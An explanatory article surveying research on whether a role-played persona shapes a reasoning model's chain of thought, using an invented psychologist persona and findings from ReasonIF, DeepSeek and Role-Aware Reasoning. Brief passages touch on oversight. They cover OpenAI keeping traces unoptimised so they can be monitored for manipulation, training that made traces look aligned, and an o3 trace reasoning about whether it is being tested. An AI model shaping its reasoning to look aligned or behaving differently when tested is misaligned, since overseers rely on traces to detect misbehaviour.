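# Does a role-played persona reach a reasoning model's chain of thought?

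## What a reasoning model writes before it answers in character

A language model is a program that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, usually through reinforcement learning, to write out its working before it answers. This working is called the reasoning trace, the chain of thought or the think block. The text after it, intended for the user, is the final answer.

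Users and developers also ask these models to speak as a persona, which may be a fictional character, a historical figure or a living person, and the final answer comes back in that persona's voice. Some do it for games, fiction or company, while others want something closer to a particular person's opinion on a problem. Either use raises the question of whether the persona governs a reasoning model's trace too, or only its answer. This question did not come up with older chatbots.

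### A trace, then an answer

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking in Character*, a paper on role-playing agents, write the model's whole response as y, which consists of a trace y_CoT followed by an answer y_ans. Since the model writes the trace first, the probability of a response to a prompt x splits into two factors:

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_{CoT} \mid x)\; p(y_{ans} \mid x, y_{CoT})$$

The second factor contains both the trace and the prompt, so a persona described in the prompt can shape the answer through the trace or directly.

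Ronacher (2026) explains in *What Is Reasoning* that a model's reasoning trace is ordinary text between special markers, which software uses to route the trace into a stream separate from the answer. The model learns in training where to put its reasoning, but it can still put it in the wrong place. Ronacher describes older models that, with thinking switched off, wrote their reasoning into a command-line tool and sent it to a destination that discards everything.

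*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result. When three Qwen3 models were trained by reinforcement learning with the trace switched off, their answers came to resemble traces. The largest model's accuracy on competition mathematics problems rose from 0.17 to 0.43, while its average response grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens. Removing the trace therefore does not reliably remove the reasoning, because some of it can move into the answer, where the persona is supposed to speak.

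What ends up in a trace depends heavily on what the developer rewarded. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, described its own procedure in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For an early version, R1-Zero, the model wrote 16 responses to each question, and simple rules scored them. One reward checked whether the final answer was correct, and another checked that the working sat between the right markers. The score r_i of each response then became an "advantage" relative to its group:

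$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Training made each response, trace and answer together, more likely if its advantage was positive and less likely otherwise. The reward depended only on the answer, not on the style or good sense of the trace.

Training with this reward raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. The traces grew longer, the word "wait" suddenly became common, and some traces mixed English with Chinese. A correct answer earned the reward regardless of who seemed to be thinking in the trace.

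DeepSeek deliberately added the familiar chatty voice later. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or to avoid pronouns. For the released model, human annotators rewrote a set of traces in a conversational first person, a language model produced more in the same style, and DeepSeek trained on the result because users found it more engaging. For requests outside mathematics and code, the designers asked for traces that begin with an assessment of who the user is and what the user needs. In one training example, a request for a short poem with a silly last line, the trace begins "Okay, I need to help the user write a short poem".

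A later round of DeepSeek's training included role-playing requests. But DeepSeek based the helpfulness reward only on the final text, so that reward did not directly favour traces written in character. DeepSeek did grade whole responses, including the traces, for harmlessness, and it rewarded traces for keeping to one language. Korbak, Carroll and Baker describe a broader commitment by OpenAI not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the traces of its frontier reasoning models.

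Open models show their traces in full, but the developers of closed models often show a summary instead. A summary in a neutral third person is poor evidence about the voice of the original trace. A forum discussion, *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, contrasts OpenAI's and Google's summaries with Anthropic's practice for Claude 4, where a smaller model condensed only the longest traces, around 5% of the total.

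### The writer and the character

A persona prompt is the instruction that assigns the role, and it can be a single line. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of how models represent their default character, gave Meta's Llama 3.3 70B a one-line prompt to be a planner who develops forward-thinking strategies, and the model introduced itself as Ethan Thompson, a strategic planner. Longer prompts add a written profile of the persona's history, manner and opinions, and often set a scene.

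The model invented Ethan Thompson itself, much as a novelist would. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, propose thinking about language models in general in roughly this way. Their account starts with pre-training, when a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Predicting a story well requires some understanding of the people in it. In their example, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. A model that had only been pre-trained continued the story with David writing a lukewarm reference. To do that, it had to represent both David's motives and the intentions of the story's author. On this account, the model acts as the story's author, with David as one of its characters.

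Post-training, the phase that turns such a model into a product, then mostly shapes one character, which Marks and colleagues call the Assistant. It makes the Assistant knowledgeable, helpful and polite. In their account, it does not change the basic arrangement, in which a writer produces a character's lines. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter version for general readers, compares the Assistant to Hamlet, whose psychology people can sensibly discuss even though he never existed.

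The default assistant is itself a persona, the one a chat model plays when nobody has assigned another, so "the model's own voice" loosely means that character's voice. Some evidence for this comes from models' internal activity, where researchers found a direction with the Assistant near one end, close to helpful human professionals. The same direction already existed before post-training. Pushing a model away from the Assistant end made it stop describing itself as an AI.

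Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. The views they survey range from one in which the network has alien aims of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask to one in which it is a neutral simulator with no aims. In between, they place a case that matters for role-play, in which one persona plays another. A model told to be Ethan Thompson might write him directly, as it wrote David, or it might write the Assistant playing him. The final answers could be identical, but in the second case the Assistant would probably appear in the trace.

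Whether the default assistant has the same status as other characters is disputed. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, an online essay, discusses Lindsey's comparison of the Assistant with a role-played John F. Kennedy. Lindsey argues that whether post-training sets the Assistant apart is an empirical question, and that a lot of evidence challenges the natural intuition that it does.

Marks and colleagues say it is unclear whether models treat the reasoning trace as the Assistant's thinking or as a computation that helps simulate the Assistant without belonging to any character. DeepSeek's template for R1-Zero presents the trace as the assistant's thinking, describing an assistant who "first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind". But DeepSeek's description is weak evidence of how the network treats the trace.

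### Three kinds of trace

In an invented example, the persona is Ilona Varga, an experimental psychologist. According to her profile, she has seen several celebrated findings in her field fail to replicate, trusts large samples over clever theories, and does not soften bad news. A doctoral student asks her whether to abandon a line of work after three studies of the same effect. The studies had 40, 160 and 640 participants and found effects of 0.65, 0.32 and 0.16 standard deviations, each barely reaching statistical significance.

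In *assistant reasoning*, the trace works on the problem as the default assistant would, and the persona arrives at the end, as an instruction about wording:

> The user is asking whether to give up the project. The effect shrank as the samples grew, so the true effect is probably small, and a convincing study would need over a thousand participants. Time in a doctorate is limited, so stopping is reasonable. Now write this as Varga, in short, blunt sentences.

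In *narrator reasoning*, the trace discusses from outside what the persona would say or do:

> Varga has seen famous findings collapse and trusts large samples. She would suspect there was never an effect here and tell the student to stop. The reply should be short and offer no consolation.

In *in-character reasoning*, the trace is the persona's own thinking, written from her beliefs, values and knowledge:

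> They used 40 people, then 160, then 640, and the result was barely significant every time. I've seen this before. Quadrupling the sample halves the effect they need for significance, and their effect halves too. I don't think there's anything there.

The same final answer could follow any of them:

> You quadrupled the sample twice and lost half the effect both times, so I wouldn't run a fourth study to see where it ends up. I'd write up all three, then find a question that gets clearer with more data.

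A student who saw only the answer could not tell which trace came before it.

All three kinds of reasoning have counterparts in published work. DeepSeek's poem trace is assistant reasoning on a creative task. *Understanding Generalization in Role-Playing Models via Information Theory* (2025) includes a prompt template for narrator reasoning, in which the model writes a thought process under headings such as the character's identity and occupation, the direction of the dialogue, and how well the planned reply embodies the character. *Guess What I am Thinking* (2025) tests for in-character reasoning. Part of that benchmark hides a character's thoughts in scenes from novels and has the model supply them from a profile and a description of the scene. The model's version is then compared with the novelist's original text.

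A single response can also contain more than one kind of thinking. *HER* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds a role-playing system around "dual-layer thinking", which separates the character's first-person thoughts from the model's third-person reasoning about the character. Ordinary traces probably mix the two, with a line of Varga's thinking in the middle of a plan for her reply.

### What it means for a persona to extend into the trace

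To claim that a persona "extends" into the reasoning is to claim one of several things, and they need different evidence.

It may be a claim about voice. The trace sounds like the persona, with her vocabulary, her rhythm and her impatience. Anyone can check this by reading, and it is also the easiest part to fake. Here is a fourth trace for Varga:

> Oh, not another shrinking effect. Right. It's probably tiny, a decent study needs a thousand people or more, and a doctorate only lasts so long. So, stop.

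The reasoning is written in Varga's manner, but its argument matches the default assistant's step for step. Nothing in the argument depends on what Varga believes or has seen.

A stronger claim is that the trace's content draws on the persona's beliefs and values and stays within what she knows. Varga's in-character trace does this. The smallest effect that passes a significance test shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so quadrupling the sample halves it. Three results that each sit just above that threshold are what one might expect if there were no effect and only the analyses that passed had survived. A reader of the profile can see where this suspicious reading of the data came from. The limits of her knowledge matter as much. If the profile placed Varga in 1950, a trace that wondered whether the student had preregistered the studies would be wrong in content, even if it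 matched her tone.

A trace can also express a character's thoughts without her voice. The narrator trace contains Varga's suspicion in prose that sounds nothing like her. *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports a related gap in the visible output, where prompts about linguistic style alone do not keep a role consistent, and models tend to break character when the scene changes or the character has to make decisions.

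The third claim is that the persona's thinking in the trace affects what the answer recommends. Reading a trace cannot establish this. The Varga example cannot establish it either, because every trace in it ends in "stop". A test would need a case where the persona and the default assistant would decide differently. The tester would then change the thinking in the trace, keep the prompt the same, and check whether the recommendation changes.

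The answer may well stay the same even when a persona shapes the reasoning. Marks and colleagues give a small example in which Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, confirmed the sum in its trace, began its answer with "No", and then corrected itself. They attribute this to a strong bias towards "No" on simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions. A bias that strong could override a persona's reasoning just as easily. The prompt can also affect the answer directly, so a persona profile could change the decision without leaving any sign in the trace.

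So a trace can have the persona's voice without her beliefs, and it can have both without any influence on what she finally recommends. Three views of the matter are in circulation, and they differ partly over the facts and partly over what is desirable:

- The persona reaches only the answer, and the trace in front of it remains assistant reasoning.
- Prompting or training can carry the persona into the trace, so that the model reasons from the character's own beliefs and values.
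- The reasoning should stay outside the character, as a novelist's planning does, even where a model could be brought to think as the character.

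## The view that the persona reaches only the answer

On this view, a reasoning model given Varga's profile and the doctoral student's question reasons as the default assistant. It works out the advice in that reasoning, then words the answer as bluntly as Varga would.

The view concerns what models do when a prompt assigns them a character and nobody has trained them to carry it into the chain of thought. It leaves open whether models can think as Varga. The best argument for it is that developers have worked hard on the character models show in their answers and much less on the character they show in their chains of thought.

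### What training puts in the trace

Anthropic described this difference in *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), which introduced the feature for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first Claude model whose working users could read. The post warned that the thinking would seem "more detached and less personal-sounding" than the model's usual replies because the company had not applied its character training, the stage that gives the Assistant its personality, to the thought process. Anthropic wanted the model to have "maximum leeway" to think whatever would help it reach an answer, including wrong and half-baked ideas, and expected some users to find the result frustrating.

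A user's paragraph about Varga is a far smaller intervention than Anthropic's character training. If the trained character mostly stayed out of the trace, one might expect the prompted character to stay out too. But the comparison is imperfect, because training applied only to answers may teach a habit limited to answers, whereas a persona prompt is in the model's context from the first word of the trace.

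OpenAI had a different reason for a similar policy. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* quotes the company's 2024 explanation that it hoped to monitor traces for signs of manipulation. This required the model to be free to express its thoughts unaltered, so OpenAI could not train "any policy compliance or user preferences" onto the trace. Wanting the model to think like Varga is also a user preference, so the policy would seem to rule out training for it. A forum discussion from March 2025, *OpenAI detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, mentions that OpenAI also recommended against optimising traces to sound nice.

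The evidence for 2026 is less clear, and much of it comes from outsiders piecing together what the companies have disclosed. In a discussion following *The unintelligibility is ours*, an essay on the language of traces by the pseudonymous researcher 1a3orn, the pseudonymous writer on language models nostalgebraist relays Anthropic's account that it supervised traces directly during reinforcement learning and stopped with Claude 4.5. Newer models still learned from the traces of older ones before their own reinforcement learning began, and some trace text reached the graders of several recent models by accident. A participant in *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3* gives a similar account and says that the earlier supervision was meant to make traces look aligned.

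A researcher who helped publish some of the traces of OpenAI's o3 model says that safety training included fine-tuning directly on o3's traces, which is hard to reconcile with the 2024 statement. So it would be wrong to say that developers leave traces alone. But nobody in these discussions describes training that rewards a trace for sounding like an assigned character. Pressure to look aligned would, if anything, make a trace more like the default assistant's thinking, as the view predicts.

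1a3orn claims more broadly that "midtraining dictates the style" of a trace. In midtraining, which comes between pre-training and the final reinforcement learning, developers train the model on selected text, often including traces from earlier models. If 1a3orn is right, the voice of a trace depends largely on the voice of those examples. The published recipes for such examples favour a planner's voice.

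*Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation* (2025) describes how to produce reasoning traces that precede creative and other open-ended writing. Its prompt specifies first-person narration, "as if you are thinking aloud and brainstorming", and forbids the past tense because the writing has not happened yet. The narrator is supposed to begin by working out the user's true goal behind the literal request. So the "I" in these examples is a writer working for the user, even when the piece is fiction.

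The narrator template in *Understanding Generalization in Role-Playing Models via Information Theory* comes from training designed for role-play. It gives the model the character's ideal reply, with an instruction to write a thought process that leads up to it. The reasoning is therefore written to fit an existing reply, with the character serving as a specification the reply has to meet. A model trained on such examples would have plenty of practice thinking about Varga but little thinking as her.

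Habits from training can also persist where the question gives no reason for them. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, compared reasoning traces from 12 open models. Their classifier usually identified which of two models had written a trace, with 80 to 100% accuracy when the models differed substantially in size, family or speciality. One of the 12, Seed-Coder, had learned to reason only on programming tasks. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it wrote a Python function in its reasoning in 20% of cases, even where the problem contained no code. A general model of the same size, Qwen3-8B, reasoned about code in 2% of cases, all on problems that included code for a diagram.

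### A planner behind the assistant

nostalgebraist, who has read a great many reasoning traces, sees a difference between companies. Claude's traces read as though the Assistant were writing them. OpenAI's have a very different tone from the answers that follow. They often use the first person, but they seem to come from someone "dispassionately planning what the assistant character ought to say", without taking up that character's point of view. nostalgebraist adds that this writer never takes the word "you" in a prompt to refer to itself, and always treats instructions as meant for the assistant.

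A published trace from o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, shows some of this division. Asked for a historical essay on household poisons, the model writes that the user is asking ChatGPT for an essay, then describes what "I" need to produce, and then says that OpenAI's policy restricts what "the assistant" may provide. In GPT-OSS, OpenAI's family of open models, the division is part of the format. Ronacher shows that these models write their reasoning in a channel labelled "analysis" and their reply in one labelled "final". Such labels make it easy for a model to learn two ways of writing, though they don't create two characters on their own.

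nostalgebraist's description fits the picture in which, as Marks and colleagues put it, a language model is an author and the Assistant its character. It also calls for a correction to the view. If OpenAI's traces already stand outside the Assistant, then they are closer to narrator reasoning than to assistant reasoning, with the Assistant as the character under discussion. A prompt that assigns Varga would change whose lines the planner is planning, and the planner could carry on as before.

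Claude's traces are harder to interpret. Anthropic called them detached in 2025, while nostalgebraist finds that they sound like the Assistant. Both could be right, since Anthropic compared the traces with Claude's answers, while nostalgebraist compared them with OpenAI's traces and was probably looking at later models. But in an ordinary conversation, the Assistant also gives the answer. A trace that sounds like the Assistant could therefore mean that traces always belong to the Assistant or that they belong to whichever character is about to speak, and only a test with a persona prompt would distinguish these explanations.

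The researcher who had helped to publish o3's traces thought that the capitalised word "Myself" might distinguish the planner from the assistant. It appears in places where English would not put it, and the researcher suggested that o3 used it fairly consistently for the persona doing the thinking. nostalgebraist had once had the same idea but had come to doubt it. Every instance nostalgebraist had seen was either buried in near-nonsense or interchangeable with "I" or "we", and phrases such as "Myself (the assistant)" had no consistent reading. nostalgebraist asked for a clear example.

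The researcher replied with a trace in which o3 had to say whether it was being tested. In it, the model writes "I can approximate ChatGPT's reasoning", recalls having seen ChatGPT's responses to such prompts before, and predicts what ChatGPT would say if forced to choose. The passage is strong evidence of distance between the writer of the trace and the character in the answer. But the model makes that distinction using "I" and "ChatGPT", so the passage doesn't show what "Myself" means. The researcher also conceded that every system prompt, the developer's standing instruction, began by telling the model that it was ChatGPT, which makes its pronouns harder to interpret. Only a few traces could be released, the researcher acknowledged.

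Another reply to nostalgebraist bears more directly on personas. Its writer had discussed this with people at OpenAI, who seemed to accept the description and to be untroubled by it. They pointed out that the character of GPT models is fairly robust even though a disinterested planner produces it. The writer added that OpenAI certainly trains its models to play a coherent character, and that this character shows up very little in the traces. This is close to a natural experiment on whether a persona trained into the answers also reaches the trace.

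However, this is an impression from reading, and nobody has quantified it. The participants also disagree about why Claude's traces sound like the Assistant. The researcher with the o3 traces suspects that training pressure has leaked into them in every generation. nostalgebraist thinks that a good starting point before reinforcement learning could explain it just as well. Either way, the voice of a trace would come from the training recipe and could change with it.

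For nostalgebraist, the planner is a real limitation because it gives users little influence over how the model approaches a problem. Someone who wants Varga's opinion of three shrinking effects needs that influence.

### Rules aimed at the trace

Several experiments have measured how much of this room there is, though none set out to study personas. Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonIF*, gave six open reasoning models 300 questions from mathematics, science and common-sense tests. The models ranged from 14 billion to 671 billion parameters and included DeepSeek-R1, two GPT-OSS models and a large Qwen3 model. Each question came with one rule for the trace:

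- reason only in a named language
- stay under a word limit
- end with a fixed disclaimer
- use JSON, a format for structured data
- write only in capital letters
- use no commas

Kwon and colleagues chose rules that software could check, so no human or model had to judge compliance. They then ran the same questions and rules again, but required the models to write out their reasoning inside the answer, between special tags, and apply the rule there. Both conditions therefore tested how the models formatted their reasoning, and the main difference was where that reasoning appeared.

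On average, the models followed the rule in 15.6% of traces and 57.3% of answers. The Qwen3 model followed it most often in its answers, at 78.7%, but in only 25.0% of its traces. No model produced a compliant trace for JSON or for capital letters, although the larger GPT-OSS model wrote valid JSON in 75% of its answers. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to add 10 and 5 while reasoning in fewer than five words. Its trace exceeds the limit before reaching the sum because it begins by describing the rule as something the user wants: "Hmm, the user wants me to reason with responses under 5 words".

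Language was the exception. DeepSeek-R1 reasoned in the requested language every time, and all six models scored above 27%. Scores near 27% mean little, because 14 of the 52 language rules asked for English, and a model that always reasoned in English would score about that without responding to the rules at all. DeepSeek had rewarded R1's traces for keeping to one language, which may be why the language rules worked when other rules failed.

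Kwon and colleagues tested whether three models were failing to comply because they did not know which part of their output counted as reasoning. Naming the markers around the trace in the prompt did not change compliance significantly. Telling a model that it had failed and letting it try again raised compliance by 16.6 points on average, but every model stayed below 45%. Part of the gain came from shorter traces on the second attempt, which made the word limit easier to meet.

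Compliance also tended to be lower on harder material. For each model, Kwon and colleagues correlated compliance in the trace with accuracy across the five question sets. All the correlations were positive, ranging from 0.39 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.99 for the smaller GPT-OSS model, with an average of 0.78. But each correlation uses only five data points, and adjusting for trace length reduced it from 0.39 to 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.86 to 0.34 for the Qwen3 model. If the pattern is real and also holds for personas, a persona would be most likely to drop out of the trace on difficult problems, where a user has most reason to want a particular person's judgment.

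Fine-tuning changed the results quickly. Kwon and colleagues rewrote traces from the smaller GPT-OSS model to obey the rules, then trained the model on them.

| Training examples | Share of traces that follow the rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 238 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 953 | 0.44 | 0.68 |

After training on the first 238 examples, compliance with the capital-letters rule rose from zero to 0.35, and with the JSON rule from zero to 0.09. Accuracy fell, which Kwon and colleagues attribute partly to training on material unlike the test questions. Still, a few hundred examples raised compliance that prompting had barely changed. This supports the view as a description of models without such training, but it counts against any suggestion that the trace can't be influenced.

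Chen and colleagues ran into the same difficulty by accident. They wanted to change how models reason by asking them to, and as a minimum check they told each model to begin its thinking with the sentence "I am a large language model." They tested this on 198 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA test and counted an attempt as a success if the sentence appeared within the first 100 words of the trace.

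Only Qwen3-8B and Magistral-Small succeeded more than half the time, both by a small margin. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote the sentence in about 90% of cases, but usually at the end of its trace. Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B tended to finish their reasoning first and then begin the answer with the sentence. Qwen3-1.7B almost never wrote it anywhere. Results were no better with a sentence more relevant to the task, a promise to check the question before solving it. Chen and colleagues then gave up on prompting and edited the traces directly.

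The behaviour of Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B fits this view. When told how to think, they applied the instruction to what they wrote in the reply instead. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, reports the same general pattern, with models following instructions less well in their traces than in their outputs.

### From capital letters to characters

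All these experiments used rules about format, length, language or exact wording, and none gave a model a character's beliefs and looked for them in its reasoning. Applying their results to personas requires assuming that a model that cannot reason in capital letters on request also cannot reason as Varga.

There are reasons to doubt this view. Hardly anyone works through a science problem in JSON, so a model has few examples to draw on, but novels are full of people thinking in character. A persona also allows more variation than a formatting rule such as a ban on commas, which a single comma breaks. A trace could express Varga's suspicion of small samples in many different wordings. The opening-sentence test is the closest to a persona instruction because it asks for a first-person statement of identity. Tang and colleagues use a prompt for in-character thinking that also begins with "I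 am" and the character's name. But Chen and colleagues were checking for an exact sentence, and a model could think as Varga without stating that it is her.

In other respects, the persona case looks harder. The formatting rules explicitly covered the model's reasoning, whereas a typical persona prompt, such as "You are Ilona Varga", leaves open how far the role extends. If nostalgebraist is right that the writer of OpenAI's traces never takes "you" to mean itself, that prompt addresses the character in the answer and gives no reason to apply the persona to the planning. The model also has to maintain a character for the whole trace, whereas the opening sentence is only six words long.

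A researcher could settle much of this by giving several models a set of persona prompts, sorting the traces into assistant, narrator and in-character reasoning, and counting how many fall into each group. No published study appears to have done so. The closest is *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), in which a language model reads a trace and picks out the distinct perspectives in it. For each one, the model then answers a ten-question personality test and describes the perspective's expertise. Researchers could use the same procedure to compare traces written with and without Varga's profile and check whether any perspective in them resembles her. A trace that contains several perspectives may not have one voice to label, however, which would complicate the count.

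Models' decisions provide indirect evidence. If personas affected only the wording, decisions should barely change with the persona, and that is roughly what happens in some experiments. *LUDOBENCH* (2026) tested language models on positions from the board game Ludo and told them to play aggressively, cautiously or greedily. Most scores for whether play shifted in the intended direction were between 0.3 and 0.5, although two combinations of model and persona reached 0.83 and 0.93. When told to play cautiously, Claude Haiku captured in 88% of the relevant positions, up from 66% under neutral instructions. The greedy persona had the strongest effects, perhaps because its instruction gave a concrete goal, to advance towards home, while the others described a manner of play.

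*A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) found a related split within the Qwen2.5 family. On two reasoning benchmarks, the effect of a persona on accuracy peaked in the 7-billion-parameter model and was barely distinguishable from noise in the 14-billion-parameter model, while personas could still change style in social tasks. The paper proposes that larger models settle into ways of reasoning that personas hardly disturb. This supports the view only weakly, because the trend depends on a single step in model size and one of the benchmarks is school arithmetic, where Varga should get the same answer as anyone else.

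*More Than Just Style* (2026) describes models that were trained towards one personality and then prompted to adopt the opposite. The trained preference usually still showed in the models' decisions, though the prompt reversed it in one test of choices between gambles. This fits the idea that a prompted persona has less effect than training. It also means that a trained personality can affect decisions as well as style.

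*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on the other side, because the effects it reports go beyond wording. The researchers took requests from real users' role-play logs, extended them into simulated conversations, and compared eight models with and without the persona on the same tasks. With the persona, the answers had more expert depth and followed procedures more faithfully, even after a correction for length. They also contained more unsupported detail about the real world, and the models' accuracy at following strict instructions fell by 17 to 30 points.

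Ji and colleagues did not examine traces, so their result does not show where the change happened. The persona may have altered the reasoning, or it may have acted later, while the model wrote the answer with the profile still in its context. In the second case, the trace could be ordinary assistant reasoning throughout, and the view would be right about the trace but wrong that the persona leaves the advice unchanged.

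## The view that the persona can be carried into the reasoning

On this view, a reasoning model can think as Varga if given the right instruction or training. The poor compliance that Kwon and colleagues found in *ReasonIF* doesn't rule this out, since a few hundred training examples raised compliance considerably. Pre-trained models also seem to have much of the necessary skill already, as David's lukewarm reference suggests.

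*Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability* (2025) proposed training models to reason from a character's perspective, and developing rewards for this, as next steps. Several groups have since built such systems. Their methods range in complexity from a paragraph that a user pastes into a chat to reinforcement learning that grades the reasoning trace itself.

### A switch in the prompt

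A guide to role-play with DeepSeek V4, a successor to R1, offers two paragraphs for users to paste. The first, for "role immersion", instructs the model to write the character's inner monologue in its trace, in parentheses and in the first person, with phrases such as "I feel" and "I secretly". The second is for "pure analysis" and forbids such monologue.

The guide comes from a GitHub repository under the account victorchen96. The browser company Tabbit hosts a translation, *DeepSeek V4 — 20260424 Version Roleplay* (2026), which attributes the Chinese original to Deli Chen, a DeepSeek employee. The attribution is very likely correct, because Chen's personal website has the same account name in its address and lists V4 among the models Chen made core contributions to. The website also includes the line "All opinions are my own", so the guide is probably an insider's advice and not company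 documentation.

Deli Chen illustrates the modes with an invented girl who hides her affection behind a cold manner. When the user greets her in the immersion trace, her heart races and she resolves to look indifferent. The analysis trace contains notes on the scene, a plan for an aloof opening in which her body language reveals her affection, and a set length of 150 characters. Chen compares immersion to an actor in character and analysis to a director planning calmly. The two modes correspond closely to in-character and narrator reasoning.

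If the user pastes neither paragraph, V4's reasoning style depends on how complex the scene is. V4 therefore presumably writes some in-character reasoning without being asked, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a persona affects only the answer.

According to Chen, the switching instructions reliably make the desired format more likely but can't guarantee it, and users should try again if the first attempt fails. Chen gives no success rate. Tabbit's *Switch between character immersion and pure analysis* is a second copy of the guide, which its editors reviewed but did not test.

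Chen recommends putting the paragraph at the end of the first user message because DeepSeek inserted it there during training. The model has therefore learned to respond to this particular paragraph, and its success would be weak evidence that an ordinary prompt can do the same. The guide also describes dictating the opening words of the trace to try to shift the model into a different pattern of thinking. DeepSeek did not train the model on this trick for role-play, and Chen says the results depend on luck.

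The immersion paragraph is mostly about feelings, and Chen reports that it makes replies more emotional, while analysis makes their structure steadier. But a model could fill its chain of thought with "I feel" and "I secretly" and still reach the same conclusion as the default assistant by the same reasoning.

### Training on first-person traces

Tang and colleagues presented a heavier method, Role-Aware Reasoning, at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025. It is meant to correct two faults in how reasoning models play characters. In attention diversion, the model focuses on solving the task and loses track of the role. In style drift, its writing shifts from the character's manner to formal, structured prose.

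Their first stage, Role Identity Activation, has a large reasoning model write the training examples. Its prompt introduces the character in the first person, by name and profile, and then repeats what the other person just said. The rest is an outline for the character's thoughts:

- a feeling about what the other person said
- the experience, knowledge or standpoint that bears on it
- the character's goals
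- a plan for the reply

For Varga, the outline might produce weariness at seeing another effect shrink, a memory of findings she saw collapse, a wish to save the student from wasting a year, and a decision to recommend stopping. The outline has an obvious place for her beliefs, unlike an instruction to sound immersed.

A smaller student model, Llama 3 8B, then learns to imitate the results. With x for the original request, y for the teacher's trace and answer, and π(y | x) for the probability that the student gives to that whole text, the loss is

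$$\mathcal{L}_{RIA} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

The loss falls as the student assigns higher probability to the teacher's responses. The teacher wrote these responses with the outline in its prompt, but the student's prompt does not include it. The student therefore learns to think in the first person whenever it plays a character, without special instructions.

The second stage, Reasoning Style Optimization, teaches the student model to vary its thinking with the scene. Tang and colleagues divided role-play requests into scenes that call for logical analysis and scenes that call for vivid interaction. They wrote two style prompts, one focused on facts and one on the character's own knowledge and feelings, and had the teacher model respond to both kinds of scene in both styles. In a logical scene, the factual trace is the good example and the personal one is the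 bad example. In a vivid scene, the labels are reversed. For example, Varga should check the arithmetic when the student talking to her shows her the data, but reminisce when the student asks about the worst year of her career.

The loss for each pair of a good example y⁺ and a bad example y⁻ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{RSO} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\pi(y^{+} \mid x) - \pi(y^{-} \mid x)\big)\right]$$

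where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the student comes to prefer the good example. As printed, the formula subtracts raw probabilities, which are practically zero for any particular text of several hundred tokens. A working implementation would normally use their logarithms.

The bad examples are also written in character, since both style prompts ask for language that suits the profile and allow vivid and imaginative thinking. This stage therefore teaches the model which manner of thinking fits a scene, while the model learns to keep the character in its trace mainly from the first stage.

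The students trained on RoleBench, a collection of role-play samples for 95 characters from film and television scripts. Their average scores on CharacterBench, a test of memory, consistency, emotion and other aspects of role-play, were as follows:

| Version of Llama 3 8B | CharacterBench average |
|---|---|
| Trained on dialogues without traces | 3.19 |
| Trained on the teacher's ordinary traces ("plain distillation") | 3.57 |
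| Plain distillation, trace suppressed at test time | 3.49 |
| Plain distillation, forced to think longer | 3.05 |
| Role-Aware Reasoning | 3.69 |
| Role-Aware Reasoning without Role Identity Activation | 3.49 |
| Role-Aware Reasoning without Reasoning Style Optimization | 3.60 |

The most striking result is how much forced thinking lowered the student's scores. Whenever the student produced a stop marker, the software replaced it with a word such as "wait". The score for remembering earlier dialogue fell from 3.81 to 2.59, and one score for keeping to the character's attributes fell from 4.14 to 2.58. Attention diversion would produce drops like these, although forcing a small model past its natural stopping point could also harm it in other ways.

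The gain from in-character reasoning is much smaller. Plain distillation added 0.38 to the average, and Role-Aware Reasoning added another 0.12. The student kept most of the benefit of plain distillation even when it wrote no trace, which suggests that much of what it learned from the teacher was how to write better answers. The comparison with Neeko, a rival role-play method, is doubtful because its scores match those of the model trained without traces on all 13 measures, which looks like a copying error.

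Tang and colleagues also had GPT-4o score the traces themselves from 1 to 5, given the character's profile, the dialogue and the response. Role relevance rose from 3.54 with plain distillation to 3.83 with the full method, but was only 3.61 without Role Identity Activation. Effectiveness, meaning whether the trace leads to a sensible reply in character, rose from 3.84 with plain distillation to 3.92 with the full method. The full method's traces were the least concise, at 1.81, and their coherence, at 2.86, was slightly below the 2.88 scored without Role Identity Activation. Tang and colleagues nevertheless claim that the full method has the best coherence and, in an appendix, the best conciseness, which these scores contradict.

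Plain distillation scored 3.54 on a scale where 3 means that a trace has some connection to the character and 4 means that it clearly centres on the character. Even these ordinary traces scored well above generic problem-solving, so a persona had partly reached them before anyone trained for it. But the scale doesn't distinguish thinking as a character from thinking about one, and a trace that reasons as a narrator could easily score a 4.

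### A plan and an inner monologue

Du and colleagues criticise Role-Aware Reasoning for mixing planning and the character's thoughts in one trace. In their view, a model needs both a planner to keep track of the profile and the scene, and the character's thoughts, which many users want to read. Mixing them makes the planning worse and prevents a grader from judging the thoughts separately.

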